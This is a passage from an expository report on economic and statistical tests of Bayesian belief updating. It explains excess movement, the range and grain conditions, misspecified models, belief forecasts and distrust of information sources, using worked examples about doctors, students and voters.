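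The numbers come from Augenblick and Lazarus, who use them for an investor with correct beliefs who values a dollar three times as much if both coins land heads. Option prices then behave as if the odds were three times too high, which is also what a wrong prior does to beliefs. Their formula for expected excess movement carries over. If the person's prior is π<sub>0</sub>, the objective probability is q, and the truth comes out at the end, then

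expected excess movement = (π<sub>0</sub> − q) × (average movement when the event does not happen − average movement when it does)

If q equalled π<sub>0</sub>, average movement would equal the starting uncertainty. A different q changes how often each kind of stream occurs, which changes average movement only if one kind involves more movement than the other. In the coin example, average movement is 3/8 for one kind and 1/8 for the other, a difference of 1/4. Since q and π<sub>0</sub> also differ by 1/4, excess movement is 1/4 × 1/4 = 1/16.

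The formula helps explain why the simulated test barely detected a prior of 0.6 when the right one was 0.5. The error was small, and with symmetric signals and a prior near 1/2, the two kinds of stream have similar amounts of movement. Augenblick and Rabin suggest that this weakness may suit researchers who want to detect bad reasoning but not bad priors. The coin example shows that they can't rely on it, because with a larger error and asymmetric signals, a person who reasons perfectly from a bad prior fails the test by as wide a margin as many people who reason badly.

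Augenblick and Lazarus' bounds imply a limit on how much excess movement a wrong prior can explain. For someone who overestimates the event's probability, a wrong prior adds at most π<sub>0</sub>² on average, whatever the signals and however long the stream. For someone who underestimates it, the limit is (1 − π<sub>0</sub>)². A wrong prior alone can therefore raise the ratio to at most 2 in streams that start at 1/2. The simulated base-rate neglect with α = 0.75 gave a ratio of 2.44. If the true ratio were that high in streams starting at 1/2, a wrong prior alone could not explain it, and people would have to be misreading their signals or updating incorrectly.

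## The case that almost any belief change is consistent with Bayes' rule

A person can misread her signals and still apply Bayes' rule to them correctly. An analyst who allows for any misreading can therefore find a Bayesian explanation for almost any change in belief. Shmaya and Yariv (2016) make this argument about laboratory experiments in *Experiments on Decisions under Uncertainty*. An experimenter who tests whether her subjects update correctly must also assume something about how they understand the experiment, such as where they think their information comes from. Shmaya and Yariv show that if subjects may believe anything about this, all behaviour is consistent with standard updating, including behaviour that looks like overconfidence or a stubborn attachment to old beliefs. Molavi (2021) reaches much the same conclusion in *Tests of Bayesian Rationality* about an outsider who sees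 the beliefs of a great many people but not their signals.

Which belief changes Bayes' rule allows depends on what people may be wrong about. If they know how often each signal occurs, their mean posterior must equal their prior, which is the standard condition of Bayes plausibility. Shmaya and Yariv give a looser condition for people who may misjudge these frequencies but know which signals can occur. Molavi's condition is looser still, because it also covers people who expect signals that never occur.

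### Expecting the right signals at the wrong rates

Suppose a thousand doctors each try the same new drug on one patient. They all start with a probability of 0.5 that it works. Afterwards, 800 put the probability at 0.9 and 200 put it at 0.4. The mean posterior is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.8, far above the prior, so the doctors' beliefs are not Bayes plausible.

Now suppose that the 800 saw a recovery and the 200 did not, and let q be the probability that each doctor gave to a recovery beforehand. A Bayesian's expected posterior, by her own lights, equals her prior:

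0.9q + 0.4(1 − q) = 0.5

The solution is q = 0.2. Doctors who expected one patient in five to recover would have reached exactly these beliefs by applying Bayes' rule. They must have thought that a patient recovers with probability 0.2 × 0.9 / 0.5 = 0.36 if the drug works and 0.2 × 0.1 / 0.5 = 0.04 if it is useless. A recovery is nine times as likely with a working drug, so it raises the odds that the drug works to 9 to 1. A failure is two-thirds as likely with a working drug (0.64) as with a useless one (0.96), so it lowers the odds only to 2 to 3. The doctors were much too pessimistic about recoveries, since four in five patients recovered, but they made no mistake in their reasoning.

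This explanation works because the prior of 0.5 lies strictly between the two posteriors. With more signals, the prior must equal some weighted average of the observed posteriors, with every weight positive. In mathematical terms, the prior must lie in the interior of the posteriors' convex hull. This report calls this requirement the *range condition*. Molavi credits it to Shmaya and Yariv, who derive it for experiments in which the analyst knows what signals the subjects could see. The condition doesn't depend on how many people end up at each posterior. If ten doctors had ended at 0.9 and 990 at 0.4, the same model would have explained their beliefs equally well.

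Several familiar biases satisfy the range condition. Take again the person whose correct prior is 1/5 and whose signal is right four times in five. For each bias in Augenblick and Rabin's model, the last column of this table gives the probability of favourable evidence that would make her posteriors average to 1/5:

| Updating | Posterior after evidence against | Posterior after evidence for | Probability of favourable evidence she must have expected |
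|---|---|---|---|
| Bayes' rule, correct model | 1/17 | 1/2 | 0.32 |
| Base-rate neglect (α = 1/2) | 1/9 | 2/3 | 0.16 |
| Overreaction (β = 2) | 1/65 | 4/5 | 0.24 |
| Underreaction (β = 1/2) | 1/9 | 1/3 | 0.40 |
| Confirmation bias (α = 2) | 1/65 | 1/5 | 1 |

Someone who neglects base rates, for instance, has the same posteriors as a Bayesian who thinks favourable evidence appears 53 percent of the time when the state is true and 7 percent of the time when it is false. Only confirmation bias fails, because favourable evidence leaves this person at 1/5, where she started, and unfavourable evidence lowers her belief. Her expected posterior is therefore below 1/5 unless she is certain that favourable evidence will come. This failure depends on the strength of the bias. If α were 1.5 instead of 2, her posteriors would be 1/33 after unfavourable evidence and 1/3 after favourable evidence, and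 a Bayesian who expected favourable evidence 56 percent of the time would share them.

The range condition is more demanding when there are more than two states. Suppose everyone gives each of three candidates in an election a 1/3 probability of winning. Some people then hear news that moves their probabilities to 1/2, 1/2 and 0, and the others hear news that moves theirs to 0, 1/5 and 4/5. For each candidate, 1/3 lies between the two posteriors. But for the first candidate's posteriors to average 1/3, a person must have given the first piece of news a probability of 2/3, which makes the second candidate's average 2/5. No probabilities for the two pieces of news work for all three candidates. With only two signals, the prior has to lie on the straight line between the two posteriors, and a biased person's beliefs would usually fail this condition.

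### Expecting signals that never come

Suppose instead that all thousand doctors end at 0.9. The range condition now fails too, because every posterior is above the prior. A Bayesian whose belief rises to 0.9 must have thought she might see evidence that would lower it.

For example, the doctor might have been watching for a warning sign in the patient's blood test that she thought would prove the drug useless. Suppose she gave the sign a probability of 4/9, and its absence would raise her probability that the drug works to 0.9. Her expected posterior was then 5/9 × 0.9 + 4/9 × 0 = 0.5, which equals her prior. No patient showed the sign, so every doctor's probability rose to 0.9. The observer of the politician's campaign reasoned in the same way when he grew a little more confident after each day without a gaffe.

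Molavi proves that an explanation of this kind is nearly always available. His setting has two dates and a very large group of people who share a prior and receive independent signals from the same source. The analyst knows everyone's exact beliefs, and the group is so large that sampling error disappears. Molavi assumes this data, which is better than any real analyst has, to make Bayesian updating as easy as possible to reject. A failure to reject it therefore cannot be due to poor data. The only things the analyst doesn't know are the signals and what people believed about them.

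Write p(θ) for the prior on a state θ and m(θ) for the mean posterior on that state across the group. Molavi requires that there be some number c for which

m(θ) ≤ c × p(θ)

in every state. If there are infinitely many states, the inequality must hold for every set of states, with the same c throughout. The technical description is that the mean posterior is *uniformly absolutely continuous* with respect to the prior. Molavi's proof then builds a subjective model in which all the observed beliefs are correct Bayesian responses. For the doctors who all end at 0.9, it goes as follows:

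1. Choose c. The mean posterior is 0.9 on "works" and 0.1 on "useless", and both priors are 0.5. The ratios are 1.8 and 0.2, so c must be at least 1.8. Take c = 1.8.
2. Let the person expect each signal that really occurs with its true frequency divided by c. Only one signal occurs here, and it always occurs, so she gives it a probability of 1/1.8 = 5/9.
3. Give the remaining probability, 1 − 1/c, to a signal that never occurs. Here this is 4/9.
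4. Let each real signal lead to the posterior that people actually held after it, which here is 0.9.
5. Let the unseen signal lead to a posterior of [c × p(θ) − m(θ)] / (c − 1) on each state. For "works", this is (0.9 − 0.9) / 0.8 = 0.

The formula in the last step always gives a proper set of probabilities. None of them can be negative, because c was large enough for c × p(θ) to be at least m(θ), and they add up to 1 because the priors and the mean posteriors do. The person's expected posterior is then

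(1/c) × m(θ) + (1 − 1/c) × [c × p(θ) − m(θ)] / (c − 1) = p(θ)

which is what Bayes' rule requires. The unseen signal has a true probability of zero, so nobody ever holds the belief it would have caused, and the model reproduces the recorded beliefs exactly. If c = 1 is large enough, the mean posterior must equal the prior in every state. There is then no probability left over for an unseen signal, and the condition reduces to Bayes plausibility.

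Any larger c would also have worked for the doctors. As c grows, the unseen signal becomes more probable and would have lowered their belief by less. With c = 2, the doctors give the signal a probability of 1/2, and it would have lowered their belief to 0.1. With c = 5, they give it a probability of 4/5, and it would have lowered their belief to 0.4. The second case is that of the pessimistic doctors above, who expected only one patient in five to recover. The unseen signal can therefore be an ordinary treatment failure that nobody happened to see.

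Molavi considers a slightly richer case. Everyone starts at 1/2, a quarter of the group rises to 0.8, and the rest become certain. He points out that they seem irrational at first, since all of them become more confident whatever they see. But a Bayesian would behave the same way if she assigned probability 0.3125 to the signal that leads to 0.8, 0.25 to the signal that leads to certainty, and 0.4375 to a signal that would have sent her to zero but never comes. The five steps above, with the smallest possible c of 1.9, give a different model, in which the three probabilities are about 0.13, 0.39 and 0.47. Both models fit the data perfectly, so we can't tell from the data which one people held, or whether they held either.

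*Misspecified Bayesianism* (Molavi, 2025) gives the condition a more intuitive form. The prior must contain a "grain" of the average posterior, meaning that the prior is a mixture of the average posterior and some other distribution. The doctors' prior is such a mixture, with five parts average posterior to four parts certainty that the drug is useless. The grain condition is sufficient for a Bayesian explanation, and a variant that uses partitions is both necessary and sufficient.

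The three conditions give different verdicts on the examples so far:

| Condition | What people may be wrong about | Prior 0.5, then 0.9 (80%) or 0.4 (20%) | Prior 0.5, then everyone at 0.9 | Prior 0, then everyone at 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bayes plausibility: the mean posterior equals the prior | Not the frequencies of signals | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| Range condition: the prior lies strictly within the range of the posteriors | How often each signal occurs | Passes | Fails | Fails |
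| Grain condition: the prior contains a grain of the mean posterior | How often each signal occurs, and which signals can occur | Passes | Passes | Fails |

Strong confirmation bias fails the range condition but satisfies the grain condition. Someone with a prior of 1/5 who ends at 1/65 or 1/5 could be a Bayesian who assigned a probability of about 14 percent to a third kind of signal that would have proved the state true.

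Molavi notes that his result holds even if people's prior about the state matches the objective probabilities, so the error can lie entirely in what they believe about signals. He also notes that people in his constructions always thought the signals they saw were possible, so the result doesn't rely on Bayes' rule being undefined after a signal to which a person gave zero probability.

Some economists who study mistaken beliefs assume that people update by Bayes' rule but start from a misspecified model. Others assume that people use a different rule, such as one with a built-in confirmation bias, or "diagnostic expectations", in which people exaggerate whatever the latest news makes more likely. Molavi concludes that beliefs about the state are rarely enough to distinguish the two approaches, because almost any non-Bayesian rule produces the same beliefs about it as Bayes' rule with some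 misspecified model. His result leaves open whether the two kinds of people would also agree about what they expected to see.

### When everyone faces the same state

All the signals in Molavi's setting come from one fixed state, so some of the models that explain the doctors' beliefs may contain no error.

A doctor who gives the warning sign a probability of 4/9 overall, and thinks it would prove the drug useless, must believe that it appears in 8/9 of patients on a useless drug and in none on a working one. If those rates are right and the drug works, no patient will show the sign, and all thousand doctors will correctly rise to 0.9. Average beliefs ordinarily drift like this when the average covers only one state. If the drug is useless and no patient shows the sign, the same doctors are badly mistaken, since about 890 of the patients should have shown it.

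The doctors who split between 0.9 and 0.4 could also have had a correct model. Suppose that 80 percent of patients on a working drug recover and 20 percent stay the same. On a useless drug, about 9 percent recover, 30 percent stay the same, and 61 percent have a bad reaction that never occurs with a working drug. From a prior of 1/2, Bayes' rule gives 0.9 after a recovery and 0.4 after no change. If the drug works, 800 doctors in a thousand should end at 0.9 and the rest at 0.4, as they did. The pessimistic model also explains these beliefs, but an analyst with data on only one drug has no reason to prefer it.

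There is a simple way to check whether a correct model could explain beliefs in a known state. With two states, one exists exactly when

average of (1 / posterior on the true state) ≤ 1 / prior on the true state

For any signal s that can occur in the true state θ, Bayes' rule makes P(s | θ) divided by the posterior equal to P(s) divided by the prior. Summing over these signals gives the average of 1/posterior in state θ, which is at most 1/prior because the P(s) sum to at most 1. The sum falls short of 1 by the probability of signals that occur only in the other state. For the doctors who split between 0.9 and 0.4, the average is 0.8/0.9 + 0.2/0.4, or about 1.39, which is below the limit of 2.

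If the drug turns out to be useless, the doctors' posteriors on the truth were 0.1 and 0.6. The average on the left side of the inequality is then about 8.3, which no correct model could explain. Francetich and Kreps's result also rules this case out, since they showed that the mean belief in the truth cannot fall under a correct model, and here it fell from 0.5 to 0.2. The inequality also rules out cases that their result allows. Suppose the drug works, but the 200 doctors who didn't see a recovery ended at 0.1 instead of 0.4. The mean belief in the truth would still rise, to 0.74, but the average on the left would be about 2.9, because one doctor in five would be too confident of something false.

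An analyst who learns the truth can therefore sometimes rule out Bayesians with correct models, even with data from a single state. Molavi's theorem shows that a Bayesian with a wrong model could still have produced the same data.

### What Bayes' rule still forbids

With finitely many states, the grain condition fails only if people come to believe something they had thought impossible. If a state's prior is zero, multiplying it by any c still gives zero, so its posterior must also be zero. If the prior gives every state some probability, however small, Bayes' rule allows any posteriors, in any proportions.

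For a belief stream, this means that a Bayesian who becomes certain stays certain. Someone who says that a candidate has no chance and a week later gives the candidate 5 percent has violated Bayes' rule under any model that gave the week's news positive probability. An analyst would probably attribute the change to rounding, because a person who says 0 percent may mean 0.3 percent. Even if she meant exactly 0 percent, Molavi notes that Bayes' rule does not apply after news she had given zero probability, so her new belief is unrestricted.

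Bayes' rule excludes more belief changes when the state is unbounded. Molavi shows that the posterior then cannot have heavier tails than the prior, meaning that the probability it gives to extreme values, relative to the prior, cannot keep growing without limit as those values get more extreme. Suppose everyone's belief about next year's inflation is a normal distribution with a standard deviation of one percentage point. After some news, everyone's central forecast stays the same, but the standard deviation doubles to two points. Four points from the centre, the new density is about 200 times the old one. Six points out, it is more than 360,000 times the old one, and the ratio keeps growing, so no c is large enough to bound it.

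This is impossible because of the tails, even though a Bayesian can become less sure, as when she moves from 0.1 to 0.5. Her old density is the average of the new densities she might have ended up with, weighted by the probability she gave to the news that leads to each. So the probability she gave to the news she heard, times her new density at any value, cannot exceed her old density there. If the ratio of new to old density has no upper limit in the tails, that news must have had a probability of zero.

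This restriction would be hard to use on most real data. A survey that asks for the probability that inflation will be below 2 percent, between 2 and 3 percent, and so on, reduces the possible outcomes to a handful of states, and the restriction no longer applies. Molavi concludes that testing Bayesian updating may not be feasible in many settings.

### How strange the model has to be

Molavi's theorem guarantees that a model consistent with the belief change exists, but not that anyone would hold it. One measure of the model's strangeness is how surprised the person would have been by her own change of mind. A Bayesian whose current belief is p can think she has at most a p/r chance of reaching r or higher, since otherwise those cases alone would push her expected posterior above p. The doctors who all rose from 0.5 to 0.9 could have given that rise a probability of up to 5/9, so it need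 not have surprised them. If they had all risen from 0.01 to 0.9, each would have had to give the rise a probability of at most 1/90.

The probabilities become very small for long streams of beliefs. When a person's belief swung between 10 and 90 percent, eight swings were enough for Augenblick and Rabin's simplest test to reject Bayesian updating. Each swing can have had a probability of at most 1/9 in the person's own model, so the whole sequence had a probability of at most one in 43 million. Molavi's argument still applies to every swing. Each time, the person expected something that would have moved her belief the other way, and it didn't happen.

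The two results don't conflict, because Augenblick and Rabin's test assumes a correct model and Molavi's theorem does not. If the model is wrong, events that have almost no probability under it can happen often.

Repetition also makes the unseen signal harder to believe in. Suppose a doctor tests twenty unrelated drugs, half of which are useless, on one patient each. She starts at 1/2 every time and always rises to 0.9. If she expected a warning sign with probability 4/9 each time, the chance of seeing none in twenty patients was, under her model, about one in 127,000. Her model could not have been correct, unlike that of the doctors with a single working drug, because the sign should have appeared with most of the useless drugs. She also still gives the sign a probability of 4/9 after twenty absences, which a Bayesian would do only if her model ruled out the sign being rare or nonexistent.

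An analyst may reasonably doubt that anyone thinks like this, but that is a doubt about which models are believable, which Bayes' rule does not address. *Behavioral Foundations of Model Misspecification* (Bohren and Hauser, 2024) studies the link between biased updating rules and the wrong models that could represent them.

### How to make Bayesian updating testable again

Experimenters can address this problem by controlling what subjects see, which analysts of ordinary data cannot do. Shmaya and Yariv show that standard updating has testable implications once an experiment's design limits what subjects may believe about the experiment. They suggest that generating the information during the experiment is a plausible way to limit those beliefs.

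The timing matters because if the experimenter hands a subject a report from a pile prepared beforehand, she may wonder why she got this one and treat the choice itself as evidence. It is harder to form such theories about a ball that she watches someone draw from an urn after she has stated her prior. She knows that it will be red or blue, and that nobody had seen its colour when she gave her first answer.

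Suppose a subject gives a probability of 0.5 that the urn is mostly red. She would say 0.9 after a red ball and 0.6 after a blue one. No belief about the urn's contents can justify these answers. They violate the range condition because both colours raise her probability, and there is no third colour that could lower it. To apply this test, the experimenter needs to know what she would say after either colour. He can ask her for both answers in advance, or compare subjects who started from the same prior and saw different colours.

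This restores some testable content, but not much. Base-rate neglect, overreaction and underreaction all satisfy the range condition in the table above, and these are among the errors that experimenters most want to detect. To detect them, the experimenter must also make sure that subjects have the correct frequencies in mind, by telling them what is in the urns and how he chose between them. Molavi thinks this assumption is most likely to hold in laboratories, because the experimenter controls the process and can describe it. The mean posterior should then equal the prior, and the martingale tests apply in full. The tests still depend on subjects believing the description, unlike the student in Noor and Yang's example, who only half believed the one her advisor gave her.

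Outside the laboratory, an analyst usually cannot rule out that people received private information between two reports. This is the main difference between Molavi's setting and that of Shmaya and Yariv. Molavi suggests another approach when the analyst can plausibly limit the informative signals people might have received. The analyst asks people for their beliefs about everything in their model, including how likely they think each signal is in each state. The answers they give before receiving a signal then determine every posterior that Bayes' rule allows them.

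Two extra questions would be enough to tell whether the doctors have a poor model or are updating incorrectly. Before the trial, the analyst asks them how likely a patient is to recover if the drug works, and how likely if it is useless. Doctors who answer 36 percent and 4 percent should move their probability that the drug works to 0.9 after a recovery and 0.4 after a failure. If they do, they have updated correctly from a poor model. Doctors who answer 75 percent and 25 percent should move to 0.75 after a recovery. If they move to 0.9 instead, and the recovery is all they saw, the mistake is in their updating.

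## The case for limiting which models may excuse a failure

The person with a prior of 1/5 who neglects base rates has the same posteriors as a Bayesian who expects favourable evidence 16 percent of the time, when it actually comes 32 percent of the time. But a person with that model would also act on it before the evidence came in. She would sell a ticket for 20 cents that pays a dollar if the evidence is favourable, and she would lose an average of 12 cents per ticket. If she refuses to sell, the model fits her posteriors but not the rest of her behaviour.

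Spiegler (2011), in *But Can't We Get the Same Thing with a Standard Model?*, criticizes economists for often dismissing a model of imperfect reasoning because some standard model, with rational people in it, can produce the same behaviour. His example is one of his own models of a market with boundedly rational consumers. A standard model seems at first to reproduce the behaviour in it, but such models tend to come with "extra baggage", further commitments that nothing in the case supports. He concludes that economists should demand more proof from anyone who offers such a standard model as a refutation.

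On this view, a wrong model can excuse a failed test only if it predicts something beyond the beliefs the analyst wanted to explain, or if people have a believable reason to hold it. This view falls between those of Augenblick and Rabin, whose test assumes a correct model, and Molavi, whose theorem accepts almost any model. Bohren and Hauser make further predictions possible by tying a person's model to what she expects to believe. Noor and Yang offer a believable reason for holding a wrong model, which is that people may not fully trust what others tell them about their evidence.

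### What a person expects to believe

Bohren and Hauser split a misspecified model into an *updating rule* and a *belief forecast*. The updating rule gives the person's posterior after each possible signal. The belief forecast is her prediction, made before the signal arrives, of how it will change her beliefs. She can go wrong in either part, by misreading the evidence or by mispredicting its effect on her beliefs.

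Every model implies one updating rule and one forecast of posteriors. An analyst who starts with a rule and a forecast has to check whether a single model could produce both. Bohren and Hauser prove that such a model exists exactly when two conditions hold. The forecast must be *plausible*, which means that its average equals the prior. This is the martingale property for the subjective average. There must also be *no unexpected beliefs*, which means that the posteriors the agent thinks possible are the ones her updating rule can produce.

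When both conditions hold, only one model fits. Rearranging Bayes' rule gives the probability of each signal in each state:

P(s | θ) = P(s) × P(θ | s) / P(θ)

The forecast gives P(s), the updating rule gives P(θ | s), and the prior gives P(θ). Together they determine the likelihood, P(s | θ) = P(θ | s)P(s)/P(θ), so the analyst has almost nothing left to choose. The only freedom is trivial, since the formula fixes only the combined probability of two signals that lead to the same posterior. The prosecutor in Kamenica and Gentzkow's example used the same formula to design his investigation.

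An updating rule without a forecast usually leaves many models open. Suppose two doctors grade each patient's result on a four-point scale and start from a probability of 1/2 that the drug works. They reach the same belief after each grade but expect the grades at different rates. The numbers come from one of Bohren and Hauser's examples:

| Result | Belief afterwards | First doctor's forecast | Her implied rate if the drug works | Second doctor's forecast | Her implied rate if the drug works |
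|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong improvement | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.18 | 0.4 | 0.72 |
| Slight improvement | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.64 | 0.1 | 0.16 |
| Slight decline | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.16 | 0.1 | 0.04 |
| Sharp decline | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.02 | 0.4 | 0.08 |

For a useless drug, the rates are the same in reverse order. If the first doctor's model is correct, the second interprets every patient's result correctly but expects four patients in five to show a strong result in either direction, when only one in five does. She would therefore pay too much for a trial. Yet nobody could tell the two doctors apart from a record of their beliefs about drugs, however many patients they treated, because each grade changes both doctors' odds by the same factor.

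A forecast can also rule out the Bayesian explanation altogether. The person who neglects base rates has a prior of 0.2 and only two possible posteriors, so her only plausible forecast is 2/3 with a probability of 16 percent and 1/9 otherwise. If an analyst asks what she expects, and she understands both the evidence and her own habits, she will give 2/3 a probability of 32 percent. Her forecast then averages 0.289, which no Bayesian with her prior can expect. If she understands the evidence but thinks she will update correctly, she will expect 1/2 with a probability of 32 percent and 1/17 otherwise. This forecast is plausible, but she never reaches either belief. Without a forecast, any two posteriors on either side of 0.2 have a Bayesian explanation, but both of these natural answers rule it out.

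### Forecasts that allow for a bias and forecasts that ignore it

An analyst who cannot ask for a forecast may have to assume one. Bohren and Hauser (2023) define two forecasts the analyst could assume in *The Behavioral Foundations of Model Misspecification*, an earlier version of the same work.

The first comes from an *introspection-proof* model, in which the person expects each signal as often as it occurs but may be wrong about how signals relate to the state. She could watch signals arrive forever without seeing anything odd. She also forecasts her posteriors accurately, because she knows how often each signal will come and what she will believe after seeing it. An accurate forecast is plausible only if her actual posteriors average to her prior, so only biases that preserve the average can have an introspection-proof model.

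One such bias is to move only part of the way to the correct posterior. Suppose a doctor starts with a probability of 1/2 that a patient will recover, and her patients' test results are right three times in four. She should move to 0.75 or 0.25, but she moves only to 0.625 or 0.375. These are the beliefs of a Bayesian who thinks the results are right 62.5 percent of the time. Half of her patients recover, as she expects, and her posteriors average 1/2, which equals her prior.

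Bohren and Hauser write that a person like this passes any test an analyst designs for Bayesian updating. That is true for a single signal when nobody checks the outcome. A second patient would reveal the error, as with the doctor who thought her signals were right 75 percent of the time when the true figure was 60 percent.

The second candidate is the *naive consistent* forecast, the forecast of someone with a correct model who will update correctly. A person who makes this forecast does not foresee her own bias. Economists similarly assume that people who put off unpleasant tasks believe they will be more disciplined tomorrow. The 2024 version of the paper renames the two cases "sophisticated-prospectively correct" and "naive-prospectively correct".

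Partisan bias shows the difference. Suppose a voter starts with a belief of 1/2, and her correct posterior is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. She slants all news against one candidate by squaring the correct posterior, so news that should move her to 0.8 moves her to 0.64. Her updated beliefs then average 1/3. If she foresaw this, her forecast of them would also average 1/3, and no model could represent her, because a Bayesian cannot think that she is biased in a known direction.

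If she expects to update correctly, her forecast averages 1/2, and both her forecast and her updating rule cover every belief between 0 and 1. Both conditions hold, so a model exists. She could be a Bayesian who expects good news about the candidate more often than it comes and is therefore unimpressed by mildly good news.

The forecast cannot distinguish this Bayesian from a partisan who is unaware of her bias, and both would fail a martingale test in the same way. Asking what news they expect could tell them apart. The Bayesian expects the news, correctly read, to favour the candidate three times in four, while a partisan who understands the news expects it to do so half the time.

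Bohren and Hauser find that partisan bias, base-rate neglect and a standard model of confirmation bias are all compatible with the naive forecast if the evidence comes in enough gradations, but not with the accurate one. Moving only part of the way toward the Bayesian belief is compatible with the accurate forecast but not the naive one, because a naive person would expect to reach extreme beliefs that her updating never produces.

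A specific explanation of the error can imply yet another forecast. In one of Bohren and Hauser's applications, a firm judges a new technology from a noisy measurement, which averages 1 if the technology is valuable and −1 if it is not. The variance of the noise is 1. If the firm thinks it is 1/2, the firm overreacts, with a β of 2 in Augenblick and Rabin's model of biases. Because it underestimates the noise, the firm also expects the next measurement to be decisive. Starting from even odds, it expects its belief that the technology is valuable to end above 0.9 or below 0.1 about 75 percent of the time. With the same updating rule, an accurate forecast would be 73 percent and a naive one 48 percent. An analyst could easily identify the naive firm by asking for its forecast, but would need very precise answers to distinguish the other two. Those two also behave almost identically when they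 decide whether to examine a second technology.

### A Bayesian who doubts her source

Noor and Yang agree that an analyst should not be free to explain away every violation, and they ask for a plausible explanation of why a person would hold the model used to excuse one. Their explanation starts from the fact that somebody else often tells people how their evidence arises, and that person may be mistaken or dishonest.

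Take the student from their example, who only partly trusts her advisor. Suppose the advisor says, accurately, that feedback is right three times in four: strong research gets praise with probability 3/4 and mediocre research with probability 1/4. The student gives this description a weight of τ, her trust, and gives the remaining weight to an alternative description. She then applies Bayes' rule to the mixture:

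probability she uses = τ × stated probability + (1 − τ) × alternative probability

Let τ be 1/2, and suppose that under the alternative, praise comes at random half the time, whatever the quality of the research. The student then expects praise with probability 0.625 if her research is strong and 0.375 if it is mediocre. If she starts with a probability of 0.8 that it is strong, her belief rises to 0.870 after praise and falls to 0.706 after criticism. If she fully trusted the advisor, it would rise to 0.923 or fall to 0.571.

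The true probability of praise is 0.8 × 3/4 + 0.2 × 1/4 = 0.65, so the distrustful student's average posterior is 0.65 × 0.870 + 0.35 × 0.706 = 0.812. Her belief rises on average, while the belief of a student who started at 0.2 would fall on average to 0.188. Both seem to favour what they already thought. On Augenblick and Rabin's measure, the first student's movement is only 46 percent of her uncertainty reduction, and an analyst would probably attribute this to underreaction or confirmation bias.

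The drift arises because the student also updates her trust. Criticism has a probability of 0.35 under the advisor's description and 0.5 under the alternative, so hearing it lowers her trust from 0.5 to 0.41. Praise would instead raise it to 0.57. She discounts evidence against her view because, if her view is right, such evidence suggests that the source is unreliable.

It is hard to call this a mistake, because the student gives the true process a weight of one half, so her model is not misspecified in the strict sense. If half of all advisors did give random feedback, students would receive praise 57.5 percent of the time, and their average posterior would be exactly 0.8. The martingale property fails here because every advisor in the sample is honest, which the students cannot know.

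For cases with two states and two signals, Noor and Yang work out every way in which distrust can break the martingale property. They assume that the stated process is true and that distrust never makes a person move in the wrong direction. Then

average posterior − prior = (1 − τ) × (true probability of praise − its probability under the alternative) × (posterior after praise − posterior after criticism)

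Only the middle factor can be negative, so the direction of the drift depends on whether praise is more common in reality than under the alternative. Trust affects the size of the drift but not its direction at any given prior. With τ at 1/2, different suspicions give these averages:

| What the student suspects | Average from a prior of 0.8 | Average from a prior of 0.2 | Noor and Yang's name for the pattern |
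|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (full trust) | 0.800 | 0.200 | None |
| Feedback is random | 0.812 | 0.188 | Confirmatory updating |
| Feedback is always right | 0.755 | 0.245 | Average base-rate neglect |
| The advisor never praises | 0.859 | 0.248 | Bias towards one state |

Confirmatory updating occurs when the alternative is less accurate than the truth in both states, and it makes people with strong views more extreme on average. Average base-rate neglect, which moderates strong views, occurs when the alternative is more accurate in both states. Beliefs drift towards "strong" from every prior if praise is rarer under the alternative in both states, and away from "strong" if praise is more common in both. Noor and Yang prove that no other pattern is possible in this setting.

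Distrust does not explain everything called confirmation bias. In a well-known 1979 experiment, supporters and opponents of capital punishment read the same mixed evidence, and each side became surer of its view. Noor and Yang show that this cannot happen if everyone has the same trust and the same alternative, because one favourable and one unfavourable signal then move everyone's beliefs in the same direction or leave them all unchanged. The two sides could move apart only if their alternatives differed.

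### Telling distrust from other errors

Distrust of the stated process also produces a detectable effect that most other errors do not. A Bayesian who trusts the process responds only to a signal's likelihood ratios, so her posterior stays the same if the signal becomes a hundred times rarer in every state. Noor and Yang call this property *homogeneity*.

Suppose the advisor describes a special kind of praise that goes to 0.75 percent of strong projects and 0.25 percent of mediocre ones. This praise is still three times as likely for strong research, so a trusting student at 0.8 still moves to 0.923. But it is so unlikely under the advisor's description that, if the distrustful student's alternative still produces it half the time, her trust in the description falls to about 1 percent and she moves only to 0.802. In Noor and Yang's own example, someone texts from a sibling's number asking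 for money. The request is probably genuine if the sibling often texts, but it may well be a scam if the sibling nearly always calls.

The other updating rules that Noor and Yang review all keep homogeneity. Augenblick and Rabin's model of biases does too, because it raises the likelihood ratio to a power and ignores how common the signal is. An experimenter can therefore test these rules against distrust by making the signal rarer while holding the likelihood ratio fixed. If people's posteriors change, distrust can explain it but those rules cannot. The change could go either way, since an unusual text from a sibling might also suggest an emergency.

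Noor and Yang prove that if a person's choices violate homogeneity but satisfy the other standard conditions for Bayesian updating, she must be updating on a mixture of the stated process and an alternative. If at least one stated process would leave her beliefs unchanged, her choices uniquely determine both τ and the alternative.

To recover these, an analyst has to see how she responds to several stated processes. With only one, distrust can excuse almost as much as an arbitrary wrong model. The pessimistic doctors, for example, moved from 0.5 to 0.9 after a recovery and to 0.4 after a failure. If someone had told them that the rates were 75 and 25 percent, their beliefs would fit any level of trust up to 0.16, each with its own alternative rates. At a trust of 0.1, those rates are about 32 and 2 percent.

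The same doctors now hear about another drug, with stated rates of 60 and 40 percent. If their trust and their alternative stay the same, their posterior after a recovery must be 0.9 − 0.375τ, which lies between 0.84 and 0.90. Any answer outside this range rules out the explanation. If the answer is within the range, it determines τ, and the formula then allows only one response to a third drug.

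This explanation cannot account for some patterns, whatever the alternative. One is that a person always reacts more strongly when the same information comes as a rarer signal. Noor and Yang prove that no alternative can produce this pattern for every process the source might describe. The opposite pattern, in which rarer signals always have less effect, occurs exactly when the alternative is uninformative.

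Another way to limit the models is to require that people are learning about something stable. Fudenberg and Lanzani's *Forecasts and Conditionally IID Models* (2026), according to Noor and Yang, characterizes when forecasts of the next signal are consistent with Bayesian learning about a fixed, unknown process, with signals independent of one another given that process. Such a person's forecasts can be badly wrong for a long time, but they must be consistent with one another. If a drug has a fixed, unknown recovery rate, the order of the results is irrelevant to estimating it, so she must consider a recovery followed by a failure as likely as a failure followed by a recovery. Suppose she gives the first patient a 50 percent chance of recovery and would raise this to 70 percent for the second patient after a recovery. She must then lower it to 30 percent after a failure. She also cannot lower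 her forecast after a recovery because she thinks a failure is due. An analyst can check these requirements from her forecasts without knowing the true rate.

### Who carries the burden of proof

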